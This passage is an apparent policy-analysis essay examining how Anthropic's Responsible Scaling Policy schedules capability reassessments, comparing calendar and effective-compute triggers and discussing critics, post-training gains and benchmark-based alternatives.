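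The ambiguity of test results is more relevant. If even a full round of tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, scheduling the round precisely is less useful. Anthropic had also already switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Much of the 2024 assessment was about whether ASL-2 was still enough, and that question had lost most of its practical importance for those models. Anthropic did not give this as its reason for dropping the trigger, but it is probably the best one available. It does not apply to the higher thresholds, such as the one for automated research, where a large jump in capability could still change what the company ought to do.

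Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, made the broader case for flexible commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), giving his own views and not the company's. In his view, a rigid commitment makes the wrong choice harder if its writers predicted the future well, but makes the right choice harder if they predicted it badly. Staff may spend time on compliance that would be better spent on other work, or satisfy the wording of a rule while missing its purpose. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, four months after Anthropic adopted the "notably more capable" standard.

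Karnofsky also argued that severe consequences distort risk assessment. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments. He expected it to be easier to be honest in Risk Reports because they carried no such penalty. He also hoped that companies would compete on the quality of their reports, even though the policy did little to guarantee that quality.

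If Anthropic's account of the three-month schedule is right, the teams kept to the schedule at the expense of better tests, which is a good example of what worried him. But his post is mainly about promises to pause development and to build safeguards that may be unachievable, and he does not discuss the fourfold trigger. He judges a commitment by how confident its writers can be that it will still seem right later. A promise to protect a model from the best-resourced governments may be impossible to keep, whereas reassessing a model after a certain amount of measured progress mostly takes staff time, and Anthropic can revise that amount if it proves too low.

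The argument about pressure also supports keeping a fixed rule. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to decide whether a new model is "significantly more capable" when it wants to release it, and a "yes" means more work. In May 2024, Anthropic defended setting its warning levels for test scores in advance, even if they might be crude or arbitrary, because clear commitments "help avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards". The same reasoning applies to deciding when a test is due.

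Some of Anthropic's other objections to detailed rules are about the content of tests. In 2024 it said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and that predefined tests could miss new risks. An effective-compute multiple goes out of date more slowly than a list of tasks, which models may master within months. It can compare any two generations of models as long as the company keeps the underlying datasets up to date.

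Version 3.0 still uses numbers for timing, since it sets an interval of three to six months between Risk Reports. Anthropic could also have kept the effective-compute multiple as a presumption. Any model with a fourfold rise in effective compute would have been presumed "significantly more capable", and Anthropic would have remained free to apply the label to smaller gains. The presumption would have required only a published discussion of the model's risks, not a pause or even a full round of tests. Nearly all the reasons Anthropic has given are compatible with such a rule. To reject it, the company would have to argue that effective compute is too unreliable even for a presumption, and it has not published that argument.

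## The case that the trigger was loosened

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its first policy with one it described as more flexible. Critics called the new policy weaker, and they had a good case on the timing of tests. It doubled the time allowed between tests, made clear that the compute trigger covered only pretraining, and dropped the promise to test partway through a training run. It did, however, allow the Responsible Scaling Officer to order extra assessments.

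The complaint about timing is the strongest, because the interval grew from three months to six. Whether the compute trigger also became narrower depends on how one reads a sentence from 2023. Critics also complain that outsiders can't check Anthropic's calculations, but they couldn't under the 2023 policy either.

### Six months, with no date attached

Stein-Perlman objected to the timing within days of the release. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) called the new schedule weaker than the 2023 rule and pointed out that the compute count excluded post-training. He accepted six months for the time being, but expected to be less comfortable once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, because Anthropic would then be relying on a result up to six months old. At that stage, he wanted Anthropic to test the final version of each model before releasing it. He acknowledged that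 such tests delay the release and so give the company a reason to rush them. Anthropic had made much the same complaint about its three-month schedule.

He also objected to the word "routinely". Anthropic promised to test its models "routinely" and to carry out preliminary assessments "as needed", but gave no interval for either. The six-month trigger is part of the definition that staff apply during a preliminary assessment, so if they don't carry one out at the six-month mark, they won't find that a comprehensive assessment is due. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

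A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team who had worked on the update replied that Stein-Perlman was asking for something the policy already contained. Stein-Perlman answered with an example. If "routinely" means every two months, staff could check a model 5.5 months after its last comprehensive assessment, find that nothing is due, and not check again until 7.5 months. They would then start the full round six weeks after the six-month mark without having broken any rule.

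Another commenter thought the update had changed which event the deadline applied to. The 2023 text seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round of testing within three months of finishing the last one. That is awkward for a company that doesn't know how long a round will take, and it presumably explains why Anthropic missed a deadline by three days. In the 2024 text, the deadline applies to the start of testing. The commenter found this very reasonable, but concluded that Anthropic could no longer quite say it did a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

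The critics were right about the wording. The end date wasn't firm either, since Anthropic only aimed to finish within a month. The policy also doesn't say when the six months begin. If Anthropic counts them from its decision on the previous model, and each round takes a month, successive rounds start seven months apart.

There was little disagreement about Anthropic's intentions. Stein-Perlman accepted that the company surely meant no more than six months, and said he cared mostly about legibility. He compares AI companies' commitments, and wording like this made it harder for him to say what Anthropic had clearly promised. He also had in mind the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of warnings about AI catastrophe. The test asks whether a policy would still keep a company safe if someone who dismissed the risks were in charge of carrying it out, and such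 a person could interpret "routinely" very loosely.

### How much further a model could get

The figures below are illustrative and do not measure any Claude model. They use Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training improvements are worth a factor of 3 a year. Over m months this is 3^(m/12), or about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Suppose pretraining progress since the last assessment stops just short of fourfold, so the compute trigger never applies, and Anthropic does no further pretraining while it tests. The total gain is then 4 × 3^(m/12).

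| Case | Months since the last assessment | Gain from post-training | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 clock runs out | 3 | 1.3x | 5.3x |
| 2023 clock, then a month of testing | 4 | 1.4x | 5.8x |
| 2024 clock runs out | 6 | 1.7x | 6.9x |
| 2024 clock, then a month of testing | 7 | 1.9x | 7.6x |
| Stein-Perlman's example of a late check | 7.5 | 2.0x | 7.9x |

Under the old reassessment interval, a model that had just missed the warning level would barely stay within the 2023 policy's sixfold safety buffer, even with an extra month of testing, whereas under the new interval it would pass the dangerous capability level before testing began. Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision, so no rule forbade this, but the new interval would not have been safe under the old design.

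That conclusion depends heavily on the factor of 3. After a fourfold rise from pretraining, post-training can multiply the total by another 6/4 = 1.5 before the buffer runs out. To use that up in three months, post-training would have to improve models by more than 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times, a year. Over six months, 1.5² = 2.25 times a year is enough. Stein-Perlman suspected that threefold was too high. At twofold a year, the six-month total would be about 5.7, which is within the buffer.

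The 2023 policy also allowed for some post-training in advance. Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model as one that had the dangerous abilities either immediately or after post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. Testers who followed this properly would already have used the best techniques of the day, so only newer techniques would use up any of the buffer. The old schedule was therefore somewhat safer than it looks in the table, as long as the testers elicited the model's abilities well. Anthropic later admitted that in some tests they hadn't, and in 2024 it dropped the guideline of spending 1% of compute on elicitation.

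A more serious problem is that the table assumes the 2023 compute trigger left out post-training. Anthropic's 2023 definition, read literally, counts gains from fine-tuning towards the fourfold limit. A model just short of both triggers could then have gained only about 4x under the old policy, plus whatever better prompts and tools contributed, compared with 6.9x under the new one. On this reading, the 2024 revision loosened the rule by more than the table shows.

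The narrower reading fits the rest of the 2023 document better, because test-set loss misses much of what fine-tuning adds, and the three-month tests were meant to catch those gains. The cautious version of the critics' claim is therefore a move from 5.3x to 6.9x.

A model would not usually be close to both limits at once. At the average pace in Anthropic's estimates, pretraining takes nearly seven months to reach a fourfold increase in effective compute, so the time limit comes first under either policy. The total gain between assessments, including post-training, is then about 2.4x under the old policy and 5.9x under the new one. The longer time limit therefore made more difference in ordinary conditions than in the table's extreme case, where the compute trigger limits the gain under both policies.

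Lengthening the time trigger from three months to six also made the compute trigger more important. For a fourfold rise to come within three months, pretraining progress has to exceed 4⁴ = 256-fold a year. For a six-month period, the threshold is 4² = 16-fold a year, which isn't far above the average of about 12-fold. Effective compute jumps when new models arrive, so the compute trigger could matter under either policy, but from October 2024 Anthropic's measurement of effective compute was more likely to determine whether it had to test.

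In 2023 Anthropic had suggested tightening the policy as the risks grew, by testing at every doubling of effective compute or by enlarging the buffer to allow for the pace of post-training. At the average rate of pretraining progress, a doubling takes about 3.4 months. If Anthropic had combined a twofold compute trigger with the six-month clock, the total in the illustration would have been at most 2 × 1.7, or about 3.5x, lower than under the original policy. But Anthropic would have had to return to roughly quarterly testing, which it said had hurt the quality of its tests.

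Anthropic had only said that higher levels "may warrant" this, and in October 2024 all its models were still under ASL-2 safeguards, so it broke no promise by keeping the multiple at four. The suggestion became more relevant in May 2025, when Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards, but it again left the multiple at four.

### SaferAI's charge of vagueness

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made a broader complaint soon after the 2024 policy came out. He argued that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions and was in effect asking the public to trust it. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience. His main example was autonomous AI, where the policy had gone from a 50% success rate on a set of tasks to a threshold based on automating or dramatically speeding up AI research.

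Papadatos mainly criticised the capability thresholds and the safeguards, not the retesting rule, which in 2024 still included two numbers. The better criticism of that rule is that one of the numbers was too large.

He was only partly right even about the thresholds. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* agreed that the new policy was vaguer but denied that the old one had been precise, because Anthropic had presented its tasks as examples that it would probably change. The new threshold for AI research also included a figure, a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) assessed version 2.2 of the policy and similarly found the risk indicators mostly qualitative, with no clear mapping to particular tests. It named the higher threshold for AI research as the exception.

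The 50% figure had also confused careful readers. Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of turning the ASL-3 threshold into a mere warning level after the fact, but withdrew the accusation when other commenters went through the text with him. One part of the 2023 policy used 50% to define a dangerous model, while the appendix described the same tasks as a test for warning signs.

One of those commenters also doubted that five tasks were enough to be informative. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger set, a model that can do 60% of that set will still fail to pass three of the five about 32% of the time, so the rule could miss a model that was over the threshold even though its pass mark was exact. Anthropic may have allowed ten attempts per task to compensate for this.

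In a later and much larger SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers found that vague commitments often make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them, and that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They argued that outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to distinguish sensible adaptation from backsliding.

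Anthropic does better than many companies on that last point. It publishes a changelog, where it gave a reason for moving to six months but did not mention ending mid-training tests. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so the scores don't show how well a company tests.

### Who can check the number

Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic chose the datasets for measuring effective compute, set their weights and calculated the result. Those choices can decide whether a model needs a comprehensive assessment. In an invented example, a new model's improvement is equivalent to 6 times the training compute on coding and 2.5 times on science, and Anthropic could defend either of two weightings. If coding and science count equally, the geometric mean is √(6 × 2.5) = 3.9, and the model needs no further testing. If coding counts for 60% and science for 40%, the result is 6^0.6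 × 2.5^0.4 = 4.2, and a comprehensive assessment is due.

The measurement is also noisy. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, as Stein-Perlman noted, so a developer has to infer it from benchmarks. He was writing about the 1,000-fold threshold for AI research, where a modest error would rarely matter. It matters more at a fourfold limit, because a developer unsure whether the true figure is 3.5 or 4.5 can report the lower one in good faith.

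An outsider could check the calculation only if Anthropic published the data behind it, and the 2024 policy did not specifically require that. Anthropic promised to release summaries of its Capability Reports when it deployed a model. It writes those reports after comprehensive assessments, so a model it judged to be below the "notably more capable" standard would not need a report. The policy did not list preliminary assessments among the material to be released, although Anthropic could put the figure in a model card. The public was therefore likely to learn least about the models that Anthropic had decided not to test fully.

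The calendar trigger is much easier to check than the compute trigger, since an outsider only needs to know the date of the last assessment. The secrecy of the compute calculation therefore mattered less in 2023, when the three-month limit would normally determine whether a new assessment was due. Anthropic also did its own measuring then, and promised to share evaluation results only "where possible". The 2024 revision relies more on the compute trigger, which makes the existing difficulty of checking Anthropic's measurements more important.

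SaferAI treats this kind of openness as part of good risk management. Its 2025 ratings considered whether companies test with third parties and disclose how often they evaluate their models, Semafor reported. There may also be legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53 a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove that a developer had skipped a required assessment if only the developer knew the figure that made it necessary.

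The 2026 rewrite strengthened the objection. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He was writing about decisions to release models, but the same is true of the "significantly more capable" standard.

### Flexible rules with outside auditors

Some critics would accept considerable flexibility if someone independent checked how Anthropic used it. Stein-Perlman moved towards this position during the 2024 discussion. He first objected that the new ASL-3 security standard was too vague, but another commenter pointed out that it was clearer than the old one about which attackers Anthropic had to defend against and how it would validate the defences. Stein-Perlman then changed his mind, writing that nobody yet knew which protections would work best, so promising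 to use particular ones would waste resources. He preferred promises about process and results, but thought that strong versions of them needed external auditing. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions. One commenter suggested giving the officer a three-year contract that the company could neither renew nor terminate.

An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could currently do such an audit. Anthropic had promised to seek feedback from outside experts and was funding new evaluation organisations, but the employee regarded a full audit as an imaginary option for now. Stein-Perlman disagreed, arguing that Anthropic could give METR better access before releasing a model and let it publish what it found. METR had said that its earlier work with companies was under non-disclosure agreements and that it had lacked the access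 for a proper evaluation.

A METR staff member then partly agreed with both sides. METR did have limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading developer. But the staff member thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, especially for lighter work such as reviewing a company's test protocol, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing a METR observer inside the company.

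Checking a retesting trigger is this kind of light work. An auditor would need the dates of past assessments, the datasets and their weights, the models' scores, and the curve that converts scores into compute, but not a biology laboratory or a month of red-teaming (attempts by testers to get dangerous help out of a model). So an auditor could probably have checked Anthropic's claim that a model was below the fourfold threshold, even if Anthropic was right that nobody in 2024 could audit its judgments about bioweapons.

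The 2024 policy committed Anthropic to commissioning a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, but the review excluded "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could presumably confirm that a preliminary assessment had taken place, but it is less clear that they could question a result of 3.9. A model could also have been on sale for many months between reviews before anyone outside Anthropic looked at the decision not to test it fully.

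The July 2026 version includes a section on external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Reviewers can examine the company's reasoning about danger, which matters more than a compute multiple. But they have no calculation to repeat when judging whether Anthropic should have published an analysis of a new model between two reports, so they must rely on their own opinion of what "significantly" means.

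## Does effective compute track dangerous capability?

The compute trigger made sense only if any model that had become much better at something dangerous would also have improved at least fourfold on Anthropic's measure. Whether that holds depends on what the developer measures, because raw training compute, pretraining performance and the scores of finished models can imply very different amounts of improvement for the same model.

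### Turning a test score into a multiple of compute

A developer can convert a test score into equivalent compute the same way it converts a loss, by finding the compute at which the old method's curve reaches that score. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The developer starts with four models built with the old method. The largest is the last model to have a comprehensive assessment, and the others used a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth of its compute. On a 200-question coding test they score 50%, 38%, 27% and 18%. Scores can't go above 100%, so the developer fits a line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. In this family the log-odds rise by 0.5 with every quadrupling of compute:

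ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.5 × log₄K

K is the new model's compute as a multiple of the last assessed model's. If the new model scores 68%, the left side is 0.75, so log₄K is 1.5 and K is 4^1.5 = 8. This is above the threshold of K = 4, which a score of 62% would have been enough to reach, so the new model needs a comprehensive assessment.

No model built the old way has eight times the compute, so the developer got the answer by extending the curve past its last point. The developer will usually have to do this, because a new model is normally better than every model on the old curve.

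Suppose the developer also evaluates the same model on two other measures. The first is loss on general text, which follows L = 1.60 + 0.40 × K^(−0.15). The second is a 200-question biology test, on which the log-odds of a correct answer rise with compute at the same rate as in coding, but the last assessed model already scores 95%.

| Yardstick (invented figures) | Last assessed model | New model | Score needed for 4x | Equivalent compute | Range within one standard error of the new score |
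|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 3.0x | Narrow, given enough text |
| Coding test | 50% | 68% | 62% | 8x | 5.4x to 12.5x |
| Biology test | 95% | 96% | 97% | 1.9x | 0.8x to 6.5x |

The model needs an assessment only if the developer uses the coding result. All three results may be correct, since the model may have improved much more at coding than in the other two fields. Anthropic planned to combine its datasets in a weighted mix, which can hide a large gain in one field. A more cautious rule would use the highest multiple from any field relevant to dangerous capabilities.

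The biology figure is close to useless. A fourfold rise in compute adds only about four correct answers out of 200, so chance can move the result from no progress to well past the trigger. If 4% of the answer key is wrong, a model that knows all the biology scores 96%. No amount of compute takes the old method above 96%, so that score can't be converted into an effective-compute multiple. This problem arises when models saturate a test, and Anthropic's models now pass most of the company's quick biology tests.

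The conversion also fails when every model in the old family scores zero, because there is no curve to extend. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with agents, programs that let a model act in many steps, because an agent can sometimes do things that the bare model can't do at all. They describe early tests of whether models could replicate on their own, in which agents could search a file system for a password but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. Tests of dangerous abilities often start out too hard for any model, then are informative for a while until models saturate them.

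### The compute-equivalent gain

The same survey is the historical source for applying this conversion to post-training. Davidson and colleagues call the result the compute-equivalent gain, and define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the second performance without the technique.
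4. Divide C′ by C.

Both models should make the best possible use of their training compute. Otherwise, the measured gain includes whatever the technique did to make up for poor training. The researchers often lacked a full curve of performance against training compute, so they could only calculate a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs to train. It beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

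They covered tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1x |
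| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80x |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200x |
| Clean science data plus majority voting | Over 6 on two science benchmarks; over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks | 10% | Over 16x for science, over 64x for mathematics |
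| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; over 130 on some language benchmarks; none on many others | 0.31% | 1x |

Several of these gains are far above four, yet none would have counted towards the 2024 compute trigger. It isn't obvious what number should have counted. InstructGPT's gain ranges from 1 to several thousand depending on the benchmark, so an average would mean very little.

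The computation a model uses when answering raises another difficulty. For testing purposes, a model allowed to spend 200 times as much computation on a question is a different system from one that answers immediately. Its effective-compute multiple depends on how much computation the tester can use, and someone who can use more may get better results from it.

The individual figures are old, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, though they thought the collection was informative. They found smaller gains from chain-of-thought in newer models. They did not know how the gains change as training grows, or how large the total gain is when techniques are combined.

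### Gains that depend on scale and data

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the size of an algorithmic gain can depend on scale in pretraining too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, is worth a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOPs and a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵.

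Suppose a developer adopts that design and triples its training compute. If it measured the design's efficiency in small runs, it would report that effective compute rose by a factor of 3 × 1.1 = 3.3. The true factor in the large run would be 3 × 4 = 12, and the developer would have skipped the model's assessment. Testing the full-size model and reading its score off a curve avoids this particular error, which is one good reason for Anthropic's choice to measure performance instead of multiplying factors.

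Davidson guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, in which case scale-dependence distorts their figures only slightly. Roughly the same should hold for a retesting rule, since scale usually changes modestly from one model to the next. Comparisons across many years are much less reliable.

Data is a bigger problem for a measure based on loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of improvements in data were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in design to using 3.7 times as much. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because a model trained on text that resembles the test text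 gets a lower loss for reasons unrelated to ability.

If the two factors multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Anthropic assumed 2.8-fold a year in its 2024 estimate. The difference would change the date of an assessment very little. With Anthropic's figure for raw compute, a fourfold rise takes about eight months at the lower rate and nearly seven at the higher one. The experiment was also tiny compared with training a commercial model, so gains that depend on scale may not have shown up.

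Raw compute is much easier to reject as a measure of dangerous capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, many of them far less. These include models that were the most capable in the world when they came out. McCandlish gave only this upper limit, so raw compute may still have grown from one Claude to the next. But anyone waiting for a very large training run would have missed some of the year's most important releases. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI. Anthropic's trigger never relied on raw compute alone, so this failure doesn't count against it.

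### What reinforcement learning adds

The most direct evidence against a pretraining-based trigger comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI, whose chief scientist had proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house index of general capability.

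oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports losses and index scores for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127. o1 and o3, which were trained to reason at length before answering, had losses of about 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Ranking these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first and show almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also compares GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

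Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its upgraded version (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, respectively.

Kaplan was arguing against a limit based on loss alone, so he had a reason to choose striking cases, but an outside estimate also suggests that capability can rise without a fall in loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rises 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Even at the low end of that interval, a loss-based measure would miss about a third of the progress. Ivanov got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data, but he doubts that the figure carries over neatly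 to closed models such as Claude.

The timing fits as well. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It noted that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing can't show how much each change contributed, because longer reasoning and reinforcement learning arrived together, and developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to benefit from longer reasoning.

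The 2024 calendar trigger would have caught a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3, but up to six months late. By the end of 2026, post-training gains may have accounted for about half of all progress, so a compute trigger that excluded them missed a much larger share of progress than when Anthropic wrote it.

Kaplan also argues that if developers limit pretraining loss, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. A retesting trigger creates the same incentive, but a much weaker one, because reaching it only leads to a month of tests.

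### The fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's data complicate the impression that loss once worked as a measure of capability and then stopped. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing breakthrough results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

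Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3, it fell by only about a tenth as much. It then fell by 0.14 from o3 to the mathematics model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

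Cotra and Denain date the roughly sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss reduction to February 2026. If a fourfold rise in effective compute lowered loss by 0.04 on OpenAI's scale (an invented figure, since OpenAI's post doesn't give a fitted scaling curve), that rise would take 22 months at the old rate of 0.022 a year and three months at the new rate of 0.156. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, the six-month limit would then have triggered nearly all of OpenAI's reassessments until early 2026, and the compute threshold would have triggered nearly all of them afterwards.

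Anthropic removed its compute trigger that same month. That trend is for OpenAI's models, but 机器之心 also reports that an unreleased Claude model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors. A pretraining-based trigger may have become useful again just after Anthropic dropped it.

Equal drops in loss also take increasingly large multiples of effective compute. On the invented loss curve from the earlier example, going from 2.00 to 1.94 takes 3.0 times the compute. Getting to 1.88 takes a further factor of 3.6, and getting to 1.82 a further factor of 5.0, because the curve flattens as it approaches the loss that scaling can't remove. If loss falls at a steady rate, then, effective compute is growing faster and faster. A trigger set at a fixed drop in loss would become steadily laxer relative to one set at a fourfold increase in effective compute.

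OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he says it could have happened because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 200, the loss per token is 0.80 for the first model and 1.00 for the second. Reporting loss per character would fix this, but it is unclear whether OpenAI made any correction. Kaplan adds that a developer can shift its loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Since each company tests on its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the levels.

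The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The cause would matter a great deal for a forecast of 2027 but hardly matters for a retesting rule, because the new model needs testing whether it reflects a lasting acceleration or a one-off recovery.

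OpenAI's loss data show a sudden fall below their trend, but two indices of capability show no such break from theirs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. The METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so a model could improve greatly on loss without improving as much at long chains of work. This is a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If it is right, loss understated progress when reasoning models arrived and has overstated it since, so no fixed correction could repair both errors.

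### A merged benchmark scale

The obvious substitute for effective compute is a measure of the finished model, which automatically includes the effects of post-training. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. As models saturate the old benchmarks, the index relies on harder ones, which removes much of the problem with the invented biology test.

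Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has grown by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At the pace Anthropic estimated in 2024, effective compute, with post-training included, rises fourfold in a little under five months, and in that time the best score rises by about 5.5 points. This is a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate because the two rates come from different periods. On Anthropic's similar index, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o, about four times the 5.5-point rise, at almost the same loss.

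Epoch's scores are imprecise for this purpose. Epoch gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1, with an interval from 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex a score of 156.2, with an interval from 153.7 to 159.7. The second interval is wider than the 5.5 points. Scores also shift when Epoch re-estimates the scale. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is at 153.1 in one of its tables and 154.0 in another. A trigger of 5 or 6 points would reliably catch large jumps, but its results for borderline models would be close to random.

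A rule also couldn't assume that each company advances at the frontier's pace. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the ECI by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores show no such break until late 2025, when its rate of progress also roughly doubled. This is a reason to prefer a threshold in points to a fixed interval in months, since the threshold measures each company's models directly.

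The larger weakness is that the ECI measures general ability. A model could improve sharply at designing pathogens while its score barely changes on a scale made mostly of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Epoch AI's findings on the pace of AI progress varied with the test used. Progress was accelerating on three of the four measures it examined, but not on the fourth, which was based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on that kind of work. The general trend could also overstate or understate progress in bioweapons research.

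Public scores also arrive too late to be used in deciding whether a model needs testing before release. But Anthropic already calculates the AECI for unreleased models, so it has a measure that includes post-training, which it lacked in 2024. Once a model was public, outsiders could compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch's, and a persistent gap would be a reason to ask why they differ.

### Which measures fail, and at what

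Raw compute fails as a trigger for reassessment. Pretraining-based effective compute is better because it accounts for more efficient methods, but it fails as the only measure of progress. It missed most of the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and didn't distinguish Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The claim that any single number fails is true of low figures, which can't show that a model is safe to leave untested because it may have improved in ways the figure doesn't cover. A high figure is still a good reason to test. The 2024 policy used the effective-compute multiple both to require tests above fourfold and to exempt most models below that until six months had passed. Nearly all the evidence against effective compute is evidence against using it to exempt models.

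A developer could track several measures and test whenever any one of them crossed its threshold. For Claude, these might be pretraining loss, a general index of the finished model, and separate scores for biology and AI research. More measures would mean more false alarms. If three independent measures each had a 10% probability of crossing its threshold by chance, at least one would do so 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Each false alarm would require about a month of testing under the 2024 rules, which is burdensome but manageable.

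Kaplan's proposal is close to this. He wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic has not yet used a number from any of these measures to define "significantly more capable".

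## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a test case

On October 22, 2024, a week after version 2.0 of the policy took effect, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as the model it had sold since June 20. The upgrade was clearly better at programming and long multi-step tasks, yet Anthropic said it had not triggered a full round of testing. Because the two releases fall on either side of the policy change, comparing them is a convenient way to test how much the change mattered. The comparison illustrates the dispute and is not taken from any named critic.

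### The June model and the fourfold threshold
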